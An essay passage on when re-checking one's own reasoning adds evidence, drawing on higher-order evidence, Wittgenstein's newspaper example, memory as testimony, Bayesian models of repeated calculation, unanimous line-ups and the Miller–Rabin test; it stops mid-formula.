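# When double-checking one's own reasoning adds evidence

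## What could be learned from working a problem a second time?

Double-checking means inquiring again into a question one has already answered. People double-check sums, proofs, medical diagnoses and whether they locked the front door. Often the check provides new information. A person who goes back and pulls the door handle learns whether the door is locked now. In other cases the person only repeats the same reasoning, which seems to provide no new information. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, disagree about what such a person gains.

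Ines adds up four receipts on paper, for 38.60, 17.45, 9.80 and 26.75 euros, and gets 92.60. She adds the same figures in the same order on a fresh sheet and gets 92.60 again. Most people, like David Hume's mathematician who runs over his proofs, would feel surer after the second attempt. But Ines looked at no new receipts, and the four figures determined the total before she started. If they support 92.60 now, they supported it just as strongly before she checked. It's puzzling, then, that checking should entitle her to more confidence.

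### Evidence about the reasoner

The natural answer is that Ines has learned something about herself, namely that she has now reached 92.60 twice. If she had forgotten to carry a digit the first time, she would probably have got a different total the second time. Her second attempt is a *re-run*, which means working the same problem again by the same method and from the same starting information. It gives her evidence about the total only by giving her evidence about whether her first derivation was sound.

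Philosophers call this the difference between first-order and higher-order evidence. First-order evidence is about the subject one is reasoning about, here the figures on the receipts. Higher-order evidence is about whether one has reasoned well. David Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, illustrates the contrast with the weather. An updated forecast may lower my confidence in sun tomorrow, and so may learning that I am habitually too optimistic about the weather, but my optimism is not evidence about the weather itself. In another of his cases, a medical resident diagnoses a patient, and then a nurse points out that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. The resident becomes less confident in the diagnosis, pending a careful recheck, although the patient's symptoms have not changed.

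Most of the literature concerns evidence that one's reasoning may be faulty. In the central example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot named Aisha calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Many philosophers think Aisha should lose confidence, though others hold that her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel she has. The entry mentions only in passing that higher-order evidence can also confirm a conclusion. Getting the same answer when working a problem a second time would be evidence of this kind.

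Christensen, following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, gives a reason to doubt that one's own agreement could ever confirm anything. Suppose Alice believes a claim on the strength of certain evidence. It would be odd for her to count her belief as a further reason for the claim, since her thinking can't serve as a check on itself. Ben, who has the same evidence, can reasonably give her opinion some weight because, as Christensen points out, her thinking does serve as a check on his.

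This is right about Alice, but besides noticing that she holds a belief, Ines has worked through the problem again, and she could have reached a different answer. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, makes this point in a footnote about a reasoner who tries several times to prove the same theorems. If she got consistent results, he writes, "that would count for something", because she could have got different ones.

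He contrasts this with a driver who reads the fuel gauge to learn how much fuel there is, reads it again to learn what it shows, and concludes from the match that the gauge is accurate. No reading could have counted against that conclusion. Epistemologists call this *bootstrapping*, which means concluding that a source is reliable from a record of successes checked only against that source. Statisticians use the same word for an unrelated, legitimate method. They draw many new samples from a single set of data, putting each item back after drawing it, and recalculate an average or other estimate for each sample. The spread of the results shows roughly how far the estimate might be off because of chance in the sampling. Below, the word has only its epistemological sense.

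If Ines's second attempt could have produced a different answer, a match must raise her confidence in the first. Suppose her confidence that the total is 92.60 is *p* before the second attempt. By the rules of probability, *p* must equal the average of the confidence she would have after a match and after a mismatch, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A mismatch would surely lower her confidence below *p*, so a match must raise it above *p*, even if only slightly.

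### Why an ideal reasoner would never check

That argument requires *p* to be less than 1, which standard probability theory doesn't allow. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, sets out the usual axioms: every logical truth has probability 1, no claim has a negative probability, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. Let T be the claim that 38.60, 17.45, 9.80 and 26.75 add up to 92.60. Like any correct sum, T is true in every possible situation and counts as a logical truth in this debate, so P(T) = 1.

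Now let E be the event that the second attempt also yields 92.60. Since T is certain, "T and E" is exactly as probable as E alone, and

P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.

The calculation gives the same result if E is the event that the second attempt yields 82.60. Whatever the outcome, the probability of T is the same as it was before Ines learned to add. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*. Under it, a rational person is certain of every logical truth and at least as confident of whatever follows from a claim as of the claim itself. Such a person would never need to do or check a sum. Schwarz concludes in *Christensen on ideal rationality* that "reasoning is a sign of cognitive imperfection."

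There is still an argument for the requirement. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) traces it to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The argument assumes that a person's confidence in a claim sets the price she would pay for a bet on it. If Ines is only 90% confident of T, she is 10% confident that T is false, and she should be happy to pay 9 cents for a ticket that returns a euro if T is false. But T is true in every possible situation, so the ticket can never pay out and she is certain to lose her 9 cents, which looks irrational.

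Ian Hacking identified the weak spot in this argument in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). The loss is certain only relative to a list of possible situations, and the argument assumes a list with every logical impossibility already removed. Ines hasn't removed them all before she adds the figures. Hacking proposed using the situations that are *personally possible* for her, meaning those she has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or some other means. Before she does the sum, these include a situation in which the figures add up to 82.60, so as far as she knows the ticket might pay.

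Pettigrew extends the idea to learning. Working through a proof rules out situations in which its conclusion is false, just as seeing a goat in front of me rules out situations in which there is no goat there. His example is a first-year logic student testing a formula with a four-row truth table, which covers every combination of true and false for the formula's parts. The student isn't irrational to start unsure, or to grow surer as the formula comes out true in each row.

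The statistician I. J. Good reached a similar view in a 1977 paper on computer chess, where he described "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thought or calculation alone. The rules and the position on the board already determine whether a move wins against best play. But a program that looks eight moves ahead may have good reason to revise the estimate it made after looking four moves ahead, even though it has received no new information about the position.

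Hacking and Good explain the first attempt at a sum well, but the second is harder for them to explain. If Ines's first addition ruled out every total except 92.60, adding again has no other totals left to rule out. Pettigrew says little about when a person counts as having ruled a possibility out, though he suggests that the process she used would have to be reliable. Ines can't tell just by looking at her answer whether her adding was reliable this time, so it is sensible for her to leave open some situations in which she wrote down 92.60 and the total is something else.

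Christensen defends this sort of caution even for someone who has proved a theorem of logic and checked the proof several times. He would not bet his house against a nickel that such a proof is correct, because balancing his checkbook has taught him that he can go over an argument repeatedly and still be wrong. Let M be the claim that he believes a false theorem because of a mistake in his thinking. M implies that the theorem is false, so any confidence he gives M limits how confident he can be in the theorem.

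Christensen uses a story to argue that a proof of the theorem doesn't justify complete confidence that M is false, even if it is also a proof that M is false. He finishes his proof, palms sweating with excitement, and a trusted colleague tells him that someone has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it, and the only symptom most of them notice is sweaty palms. It would be absurd for him to reply that his proof shows he made no mistake. If that reply fails here, it also fails in the ordinary case, because it doesn't depend on the doubt being small.

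Christensen thinks that even an ideal reasoner should have doubts of this kind. Schwarz disagrees, because on his view an ideal reasoner is certain of logical truths without having derived them, so evidence that her derivations are unreliable is irrelevant. She might still work through some proofs to test her own faculties, comparing the results with truths she already knew. He accepts, however, that Christensen's caution makes some sense for people who can't see everything that follows from their evidence. Ines is one of those people, so the dispute about ideal reasoners doesn't affect her case. But she has no list of known truths to check her results against, so she can only compare her second answer with her first.

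### Slips, systematic errors and four kinds of check

The value of that comparison depends on how she makes mistakes. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen recommends that a reasoner with grounds for self-doubt treat herself as a kind of measuring device. His character Alicia draws a conclusion about some people's birthdays with 99% confidence, then learns that someone has drugged her. She knows from experience that 30% of her confident conclusions on such problems are wrong when she is under the drug's influence. She treats her conclusion as a reading from an instrument that is right 70% of the time, and so becomes about 70% confident in it.

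Seen this way, Ines's totals are two readings from one instrument. A bathroom scale may vary by half a kilo from one weighing to the next. Its zero may also be set wrong, so that it adds two kilos every time. Weighing oneself again helps with the variation but doesn't correct the zero.

A *slip* is a chance error in reasoning that would probably not recur if the work were done again. If Ines had forgotten to carry a digit, she would have written 82.60, and a second attempt would very likely have exposed the mistake. A *systematic error* comes from the method, the assumptions or the reading of the problem, and it recurs each time. Suppose the second receipt is smudged and really says 11.45, but Ines reads it as 17.45 both times. She adds correctly and gets 92.60 twice, although she spent 86.60. How much evidence her second attempt adds, which statisticians would express as a Bayes factor,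 depends largely on what share of her errors are systematic.

People call several activities "double-checking", though they catch different mistakes. In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard counts someone as double-checking if she inquires into a matter on which she had already formed a belief, and has not forgotten forming it. Ines could meet that definition in at least four ways.

She could reread her first sheet, checking the carried digits and the subtotals of 56.05 and 65.85 for mistakes. This is quick, but seeing her old figures makes her follow the same reasoning as before. She could instead do a re-run, as she did, and work out each step afresh, though she remembers her earlier answer and may stop looking for mistakes as soon as she gets 92.60 again.

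She could also use a different method, such as starting from 92.60 and subtracting the receipts one at a time to see whether anything is left over. Woodard gives the example of a student who solves an equation, gets *x* = 15, and then puts 15 back into the equation to see whether it holds. In another of Woodard's examples, biologists already know from light microscopes that blood platelets contain certain dense bodies. They look again with an electron microscope, which works by a different physical process and so is open to different sources of error.

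Finally, Ines could hand the receipts to a friend. If she judges, before hearing his answer, that he is as likely as she is to get this kind of question right, he is her *epistemic peer*. If he then says 86.60, his answer is both testimony in favor of 86.60 and higher-order evidence that her own reasoning went wrong, as Christensen observes of such cases.

An *independent check* is a test that would probably not go wrong where the original reasoning did. Whether a test is independent depends on the error, so these four shouldn't be ranked from weakest to strongest. Subtracting the receipts from 92.60 should expose a forgotten carry, but it won't expose the smudge, since Ines will subtract the same 17.45 that she added. Her friend may also read the smudged digit as a 7, however good he is at arithmetic. Her bank statement, which lists a payment of 11.45, would reveal the misreading without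 any adding.

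## Does a second copy of the same newspaper confirm the first?

In *Philosophical Investigations*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) imagined someone who buys several copies of the morning paper "to assure himself that what it said was ..." Every copy comes off the same press, so they will all carry the same story whether or not it is true. On her second sheet, Ines put the same four figures through the same procedure, so the matching total is perhaps no more surprising or informative than a matching second copy of the paper.

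But Wittgenstein's newspaper buyer appears in brackets in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, in the middle of an argument about what it takes for a word to have a meaning, not about arithmetic or evidence in general.

### The table in the imagination

The argument concerns what Wittgenstein calls a private language. Its words would refer to sensations that only the speaker can know about, so nobody else could understand it. P. M. S. Hacker, quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2012), holds that most modern philosophers have assumed that the languages we all speak are private in this way.

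In section 258 Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in such a language, writing "S" on each day that he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation as he writes the sign, and relies on himself to remember the connection correctly. But nothing distinguishes remembering it correctly from merely seeming to. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right," he writes, and in that case it makes no sense to talk about "right".

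The diarist might answer that before each entry he can look up "S" in a mental table that pairs it with the original sensation. Wittgenstein discusses such tables in section 265. A real dictionary can justify translating one word by another, and he asks whether a dictionary that exists only in the imagination could do the same. An imagined opponent suggests that it would provide a subjective justification. Wittgenstein replies that "justification consists in appealing to something independent." The German for "something independent" is *eine unabhängige Stelle*, and *Stelle* can mean an office or official body that one applies to, so Hacker and Joachim Schulte translate the phrase as "an independent authority" in the 2009 edition of *Philosophische Untersuchungen*.

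The opponent then tries an everyday case. He isn't sure that he has remembered a train's departure time, so he recalls how the timetable page looked, and he takes this to be checking one memory against another. Wittgenstein replies that this doesn't help the diarist, because the process has to produce a memory that is actually correct. If the mental picture of the timetable could not itself be tested, it could not confirm the first memory. Wittgenstein illustrates this with the newspaper buyer and then with an imagined experiment. Consulting an imaginary table is not looking something up, just as imagining the outcome of an imagined experiment is not obtaining a result.

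Wittgenstein's sentence begins with "if", so it doesn't imply that picturing the timetable is useless, though readers can easily take it that way. A passenger can test his picture of a timetable by walking to the station and reading the real one, and over the years he will learn whether he is good at remembering pages. Rush Rhees, one of the book's editors, made this point in unpublished notes from 1954, which Munz (2024) reproduces in *Discussions of a Private Language*. Rhees thought the passenger can check his memory by picturing the page, whereas the private diarist could not even distinguish a memory from a fantasy. The newspaper buyer illustrates the diarist's situation.

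Wittgenstein used a similar example in his Cambridge lectures, which Munz also discusses. Each person in a group has a private colour chart and consults it before picking out a crayon. An inspector looks at the charts and finds that every patch has turned grey, though everyone has gone on picking the right crayons. Looking at the charts therefore wasn't what made their choices correct. Ines's second sheet differs from a grey chart because the total she wrote at the bottom depended on what she got when she added up the column. She wrote 92.60, but she would have written 82.60 if she had got that instead.

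Wittgenstein's newspaper example doesn't establish that consulting the same source twice never adds support. He was asking whether there is any such thing as using "S" correctly, and he didn't discuss how probable it is that someone has got something right. The receipts have a correct total, whatever Ines thinks it is. His contrast with experiments in section 267, where he considers imagining load tests on the material for a bridge, doesn't apply to her case either. Imagining a load test doesn't test the material, but someone who adds numbers in their head is still doing the sum, and can get a different answer the second time.

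### Does every check need a further check?

In "Can There Be a Private Language?" (1954), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer replied to Wittgenstein by imagining a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on his island since infancy and invents his own words, including words for his sensations. When Crusoe names a sensation, he has only his memory to go on. Ayer accepted this but argued that Crusoe can still identify the sensation rightly or wrongly, because verification always has to stop somewhere.

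Suppose the passenger does go to the station. When he reads 10:17 on the printed timetable, he has to trust his eyes, and if he asks the clerk to read it out, he has to trust his ears. Each check ends with him recognizing something. If he had to test that recognition before relying on it, he would need another test, and then another, and nobody could ever confirm a departure time. So we must be allowed to rely on recognizing some things without a further check, and Ayer saw no reason to exclude sensations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes a more general version of this objection, that if Wittgenstein's argument depends on doubting memory, it rules out public languages as well as private ones.

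Rhees answered that Wittgenstein requires only that checking a memory would make sense, not that anyone doubt their memory. We usually don't need to check what we remember, and memory errors have to be the exception if we are to distinguish remembering correctly from remembering incorrectly at all. The passenger doesn't test his eyesight at the station, but he knows what it would be like to discover that he had misread the timetable, whereas the private diarist can't say what it would be like to discover that he had misremembered "S".

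The philosopher C. W. K. Mundle objected that a man with stomach trouble might write "E" in a diary whenever he feels a certain twinge, find that several days of sickness always follow, and use the entries to cancel his dinner engagements. Mundle thought it would be dogmatic to insist that "E" means nothing to him. Munz agrees that this diary is useful, but it isn't private in Wittgenstein's sense, since the man can explain his entries to a doctor.

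I think Rhees is right that something can go unchecked and still be checkable, and this is enough to answer Ayer's regress. It doesn't settle whether a private language is possible. A defender of Ayer can still ask why the diarist couldn't be wrong about "S" without anyone ever discovering it. That dispute doesn't affect Ines, because her sums can be checked on either view.

Ayer's argument also matters to Ines because it shows that a check can confirm something without having been checked itself. She can learn from her bank statement without first auditing the bank. As a rule about evidence, Wittgenstein's demand can require at most that a check had a real chance of coming out differently if the original answer was wrong. The passenger's picture of the timetable might meet this condition. It could contradict the time he had in mind if he retains some visual trace of the page, but not if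 he is only imagining a page with 10:17 on it because he already believes the train leaves then.

### Copies, editions and rival papers

Ayer also attacked the newspaper example directly, in remarks that Munz quotes. He pointed out that there is nothing absurd about buying a different newspaper to check the first. Even with only one newspaper, it would be sensible to buy several copies and compare them if some might have misprints that others don't.

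Munz finds this unconvincing, arguing that a different newspaper would turn the example into a public one, that misprints can be detected in other ways, and that it is unclear which copy would count as the original. Rhees thought that Ayer had missed the purpose of the example, which was to describe a case where checking makes no sense. Rhees is right about the purpose, but Ayer has a point about misprints. A reader who sees 17 where the paper should have printed 11 will often not notice anything odd. Comparing copies would help him even if he didn't know which was the original, as long as they didn't all contain the same misprint.

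However, Ayer's buyer learns what the newspaper meant to print, not whether it was true, which is what Wittgenstein's buyer wanted to know. A news story can go wrong at several stages, and which mistakes a buyer could catch depends on what they buy.

Suppose the paper carries a story that a warehouse fire injured 17 people. A hospital spokesman gave the number to a news agency reporter, and the agency sent the story to dozens of newspapers. An editor at this paper shortened it, the press printed it, and a man read it. He doubts the number and goes out to buy something to check it against.

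A second copy could show a reader that a blot had turned an 11 into a 17 in the first, or that he had read too fast. It won't help if the typeface makes him mistake 1s for 7s, because he will misread the second copy the same way. It also won't reveal any mistake made before printing.

A second edition, printed later that day, might correct the editor's mistakes, and the news agency's too if a correction has come in. But the reader needs to know whether anyone looked at the story again. If the staff were busy with other pages and reprinted the paragraph about the fire unchanged, the second edition adds no more evidence than another copy of the first would.

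If a reader buys a rival paper that ran the same wire story, it will probably have the right digit where the first paper's editor mistyped one, because a different editor handled it, but any error by the agency will be in both papers. This purchase is the easiest to overrate, because the rival has its own name and headline, and perhaps its own wording. Even with ten such papers, the reader would have only the agency's word for what the spokesman said.

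Finally, he could buy a paper that sent its own reporter to the hospital. If the agency's reporter misheard the spokesman, the second reporter probably didn't make the same mistake. But if the spokesman was misinformed and both reporters relied on him, both papers will be wrong. A reporter who counted the names on the admissions list would have avoided that error too.

Ines's re-run is like an editor throwing away his article and writing it again from the same wire story, because she goes back to the receipts and works out the total again. If the editor mistyped a digit the first time, he probably won't do so again, but if the number in the wire story was wrong, it will be wrong in both versions. Buying a second copy of the newspaper is more like photocopying Ines's first sheet, since nobody works out the number again when the press prints another copy.

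Adding the receipts again is about as good as checking the rival paper if she forgot a carry, but no better than reading a second copy of the same paper if the error is in the smudged receipt, which she reads as 17.45 both times. Her friend, working from the same receipts, is like a rival paper that uses the same wire service. Her bank statement is like a paper with its own reporter.

### Is a remembered answer a second witness?

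Ines might also seem to have a second source if she has put the first sheet away but remembers that the total was 92.60. Perhaps she can treat this memory as testimony from her earlier self, as she would treat her friend's answer.

David James Barnett (2015), in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, argues that ordinary memory isn't like testimony from a former self. In his main example, a detective examines some clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later he reports this to the chief of police without going over the clues again. The chief knows only that the detective thinks it was Plum, so he needs reasons to think that the detective is reliable. The detective's reasons are still the clues, even while he isn't thinking about them. Years later, having forgotten the case, the detective finds a diary in which he had written that it was Plum. Now he is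 in the chief's position, and has to decide whether to trust his former self.

The rival view, which Barnett calls the diary model, treats all remembering as like reading a diary. On this view, when I remember something, my evidence is that I seem to remember it, plus whatever reasons I have for trusting my memory. Barnett objects with a case in which I came to believe one thing on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday I recall both conclusions without going back over my reasons, though I have forgotten nothing and learned nothing new. The first belief still seems justified and the second still seems unjustified. The diary model can't allow this difference, because I seem to remember both equally well and have the same grounds for trusting my memory about each.

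It would be different if I had forgotten both matters and then read the two conclusions, without the reasons, in an old diary. Accepting only one would then be irrational, because I would have nothing to choose between them. Barnett explains that memory keeps a belief together with the reasons it was based on, whereas someone who reads a long-lost diary forms a new belief for a new reason, which is that the diary contains that entry.

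The philosopher John Pollock preferred something like the diary model because people can think about only around seven items at once, so nobody has the whole of a long argument in mind when they reach the end. He inferred that they must rely on what they seem to remember about the earlier steps. This would apply to Ines as soon as she stopped thinking about her first subtotal, 56.05. Barnett replies that people still believe things they aren't currently thinking about, and that these beliefs can still serve as their reasons. That seems right to me, because otherwise anyone doing a long calculation would be partly taking their own word for the earlier steps.

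If Barnett is right, remembering 92.60 gives Ines no additional evidence that the figure is correct. Her reasons for believing it are still the receipts and the adding she did, and recalling the answer five times would not add to them.

She can still use her first total of 92.60 as evidence about her adding, as she does when she compares it with the second total. Barnett's argument is about what supports a belief that one simply retains, and he grants that the diary model is partly right about harder cases, such as when people have evidence against their memories. But she mustn't count the first attempt twice. If it already made her 90% confident, the second total is her only new evidence.

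It would be different if Ines found the first sheet in a drawer ten years later, with the receipts clipped to it, and didn't remember adding them up. The total would then be testimony, and she could add up the receipts again before looking at it and compare the two answers. But she would have read the receipts both times, so if she misread a smudged 11.45 as 17.45 the second time, she probably made the same mistake the first time.

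## How much should confidence rise when the second answer matches the first?

Ines could have got 92.60 both times in three ways. She may have added the right figures correctly, misread the smudged receipt and then added correctly, or made two different slips that happened to give the same wrong total. How confident she should be depends on how likely each of these was before she started. Nobody has measured Ines's error rates, but a small model with invented rates shows how much the second total should raise her confidence, and why a third would raise it hardly any further.

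### Three ways to get the same answer

Let *s* be the probability that Ines has made a systematic error, such as a misreading, that will give her the same wrong total every time she adds without slipping. On each attempt she has a probability *e* of slipping, which produces one of *m* other wrong totals, all equally likely. Slips on different attempts are independent, so forgetting a carry the first time makes her no more likely to forget it the second time.

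If she makes *n* attempts, she can get the same total every time in three ways. The first is to make no systematic error and never slip, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − e)ⁿ. Her total is right only in this case. The second is to make a systematic error and never slip, which has probability s(1 − e)ⁿ. The third is to slip every time and get the same wrong total. The probability that she slips every time is eⁿ. Her first slip can lead to any of the *m* wrong totals, and each later slip has a one in *m* chance of leading to the same one, so the probability of the third case is eⁿ/mⁿ⁻¹. The model leaves out flukes, such as a slip that happens to cancel out a misreading.

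The probability that her total is right is the first of these divided by the sum of all three:

P(correct | n matching totals) = (1 − s)(1 − e)ⁿ / [(1 − s)(1 − e)ⁿ + s(1 − e)ⁿ + eⁿ/mⁿ⁻¹]

Suppose Ines makes a systematic error on 2% of such problems (s = 0.02) and slips on 10% of attempts (e = 0.10), and a slip can lead to ten different totals (m = 10).

| Matching totals | No error | Systematic error, no slips | Same slip every time | Probability that the total is right |
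|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8820 | 0.0180 | 0.1000 | 0.882 |
| 2 | 0.7938 | 0.0162 | 0.0010 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 0.7144 | 0.0146 | 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.3417 | 0.0070 | almost 0 | 0.980 |

After one attempt, slips are her main worry. A matching second total makes that explanation about a hundred times less likely, and her confidence rises from 88% to 98%. But it is no evidence against a misreading, because the terms for a correct total and for a systematic error contain the same factor, (1 − e)ⁿ. As *n* grows, the term for repeated slips vanishes, the common factor cancels, and the probability that her total is correct approaches 1 − s. Even a hundred matching totals would leave Ines 98% confident, and to go higher she would need an independent check, such as her bank statement.

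### The share of errors that recur

Statisticians use the Bayes factor to measure how much a matching re-run should raise confidence in the first answer. It is the probability of a match if the first answer is right, divided by the probability of a match if it is wrong. Multiplying the odds that the answer was right before the re-run by the Bayes factor gives the odds after it.

If Ines's first total is right, she will get it again unless she slips, so the probability of a match is 1 − e. If it's wrong, the probability depends on why. Let *q* be the *recurrence share*, which is the fraction of her first-attempt errors that come from a systematic error. In those cases she will also repeat her answer unless she slips. In the remaining fraction, 1 − q, her first answer was a slip, and to repeat it she must slip again and land on the same total, which has probability e/m. So

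Bayes factor = (1 − e) / [q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e/m]

With the figures above, 11.8% of Ines's first answers are wrong. Systematic errors account for 1.8 percentage points of this and slips for the other 10, so q = s(1 − e)/[s(1 − e) + e] = 0.018/0.118, or about 0.15. The Bayes factor is then 6.2. Her odds of being right after one attempt were 0.882 to 0.118, or about 7.5 to 1. Multiplying them by 6.2 gives about 46 to 1, which is the 97.9% probability in the table.

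Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 1 − e gives

Bayes factor = 1 / [q + (1 − q) × e/(m(1 − e))]

The second term in the brackets is the chance of making the same slip twice. If slips are uncommon and can go wrong in many ways, this term is tiny, and unless *q* is tiny too, the Bayes factor is close to 1/q. For Ines, 1/q is 6.6, close to the exact value of 6.2. So someone who knows what share of their errors recur can roughly estimate how much a matching answer raises the odds. If half of them recur, a matching answer about doubles the odds.

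The next table is for people who get 10% of first attempts wrong but differ in how many of those errors are systematic. It again assumes that slips can lead to ten different answers.

| Recurrence share (q) | Bayes factor of one match | Confidence after one match | Ceiling after unlimited matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 9.2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.9 | 97.2% | 97.3% |
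| 0.50 | 2.0 | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 90% |

These people all start out 90% confident, but a matching second answer makes one of them almost certain and leaves another at 90%. In each case, the first re-run raises confidence nearly as far as any number of matching re-runs could.

Careful people gain less from repeating their work because they have already avoided most of the errors that repeating it would catch. If Ines slipped on only 1% of attempts but misread receipts as often as before, she would be 97% confident after her first attempt, and about two thirds of her remaining errors would be misreadings. A matching second total would multiply her odds of being right by only 1.5 and raise her confidence to 98%, the same limit as before.

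The model also assumes that Ines starts afresh. If remembering 92.60 influences her second attempt, some of her slips behave like systematic errors and *q* is higher than it looks. She can't work out *q* from how often she agrees with herself, because she needs the right answer to identify either kind of error. For both people and language models, estimates of *q* come from problems whose answers somebody else knows.

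### When agreement is too good to be true

In the model so far, extra matches may not raise confidence in the answer, but they never lower it. They can lower it if the systematic error also prevents slips.

Suppose Ines types her receipts into a spreadsheet instead of adding them on paper. One time in ten she mistypes a digit, and the total comes out wrong. But there is also a 2% chance that someone has accidentally typed a number over the formula that calculates the total, in which case the same wrong total appears whatever she enters. Her typing mistakes then make no difference, so the probability of getting *n* matching totals from a broken spreadsheet is simply *s*, and slips matter only if the formula is intact:

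P(correct | n matching totals) = (1 − s)(1 − e)ⁿ / [(1 − s)(1 − e)ⁿ + s + (1 − s)eⁿ/mⁿ⁻¹]

With the same numbers as before, her confidence is 88.2% after one attempt and 97.4% after two matching totals. It then falls to 97.3% after three, 94.5% after ten and 86% after twenty. After thirty-seven, she should think the total is more likely wrong than right. A person who mistypes one entry in ten has only a 35% chance of getting through ten attempts without a mistake, so each further match makes it more likely that the total doesn't depend on what she types.

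By the same reasoning, a different total on the third attempt would raise her confidence in the original total from 97.4% to 98.8%, because it would show that the formula still works. Normally a match raises confidence and a mismatch lowers it, but here a match would lower it, so a mismatch has to raise it.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They took their error rates from an experiment with a simulated crime. When the culprit was in the line-up, witnesses identified him 52% of the time. When he was absent, 80% of witnesses still picked somebody, so an innocent suspect in a line-up of six had about a 13% chance of being chosen. Gunn and colleagues also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description, and that 90% of witnesses in a biased line-up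 pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty.

If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, these figures give a probability of guilt of 79% after one identification, 91% after two and 94% after three. A fourth lowers it to 92%, and after ten unanimous identifications it is 59%. It never reaches 95%. The probability falls because honest witnesses in a fair line-up disagree so often that ten identifications in a row would be extraordinary even if the suspect were guilty. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at the fifth witness, and ten identifications are weaker evidence than three.

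In the line-up the probability falls back toward 50%, whereas Ines's falls toward zero. A biased line-up contains guilty suspects as often as innocent ones, so discovering the bias only cancels the evidence, but an overwritten formula, as described here, always displays a wrong total. Gunn and colleagues also consider a fault that makes a test less informative but not worthless. Confidence then rises, falls as the fault becomes apparent, and eventually rises again, because even a poor test will settle the question if it is repeated often enough.

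Gunn and colleagues connect their result to a Talmudic rule for the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which had 23 judges for most capital cases. If all the judges voted to convict, the court acquitted the defendant. The Talmud's own explanation is that a death sentence had to wait until the next day in the hope that someone would think of a new point for the defense. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule also makes statistical sense, since unanimity among so many judges suggests that something has gone wrong with the trial. Their argument is weaker here than in the line-up case because the judges talked to each other, so their votes weren't independent, and because the chance of a biased trial is a guess.

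The figures for line-ups are also partly guesswork. A real bias may be slight or affect only some of the witnesses, and Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on how such biases are distributed. Further agreement counts against an answer only when a faulty process would repeat its answer more reliably than a sound one. The overwritten spreadsheet meets that condition, but the smudged receipt doesn't, because misreading a figure doesn't make Ines any better at adding. Getting 92.60 on paper many times therefore wouldn't count against that total, though the extra repeats would add little.

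### A test that is worth repeating

For some problems, it's possible to design a check that makes almost no systematic errors, so every repeat adds evidence. The best-known example is the Miller–Rabin test, a quick way to check whether a number is prime, meaning that it is greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself. Cryptographic software needs primes with hundreds of digits, and searching for factors of numbers that large takes far too long. Gary Miller published the mathematics behind the test in 1976, and Michael Rabin proved in 1980 how often it can go wrong.

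*Four primality testing algorithms* (2008) describes the test as one simple step repeated with different random starting values. Each starting value, or *base*, is a number smaller than the one under test. For 91, the step is to raise the base to the 45th power, divide by 91 and look at the remainder. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1 or 90 for every base. With base 2 it is 57, which proves that 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal that it equals 7 × 13. With base 10, however, the remainder is 90, so 91 passes. (Some numbers require a few more calculations per base, but the principle is the same.)

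Someone who tried base 10 again would get 90 again and learn nothing. But 91 passes with only 18 of the 90 possible bases, so someone who picks a new base at random has an 80% chance of showing that 91 isn't prime, no matter how many times it has already passed. Rabin proved that no composite number (a product of smaller numbers) can pass with more than a quarter of its bases.

Since a prime always passes and a composite passes at most a quarter of the time, each pass has a Bayes factor of at least 4. About one in a thousand numbers of the size used in cryptography is prime. Ten passes multiply the odds by at least 4¹⁰, a little over a million, turning odds of about a thousand to one against into at least about a thousand to one in favor. Ten more passes raise the odds to at least about a billion to one. Ines's second addition multiplied her odds by 6 and her third barely changed them, whereas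 a pass with the twentieth base still multiplies the odds by at least 4, as the first did.

For most numbers, the test is much more reliable than this. Rabin's bound covers even the composites most likely to pass, and few composites are nearly that likely to. *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) recounts a result by Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance about randomly chosen odd numbers. If such a number has 500 binary digits and passes even once, it is extremely unlikely to be composite.

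The independence comes from choosing the bases at random. A program that always used the same list of bases would make the same mistakes every time it ran, and an attacker who knew the list could look for a composite that passes with all of them. *Ours go to 211* (2026) presents composite numbers that pass a closely related test with 47 different prime bases, the largest of which is 211. Repeating that test on one of these numbers with the same bases would produce 47 more passes.

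Even random bases can't protect against a fault in the computer. In their paper on unanimous evidence, Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance that a stray cosmic ray flips one particular bit of the program in memory, so that it accepts every number. If the program stays in memory for a month, they put this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. Call this probability *p*. For a composite that is as hard to catch as Rabin's theorem allows, the chance of accepting it after *k* bases is

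4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p

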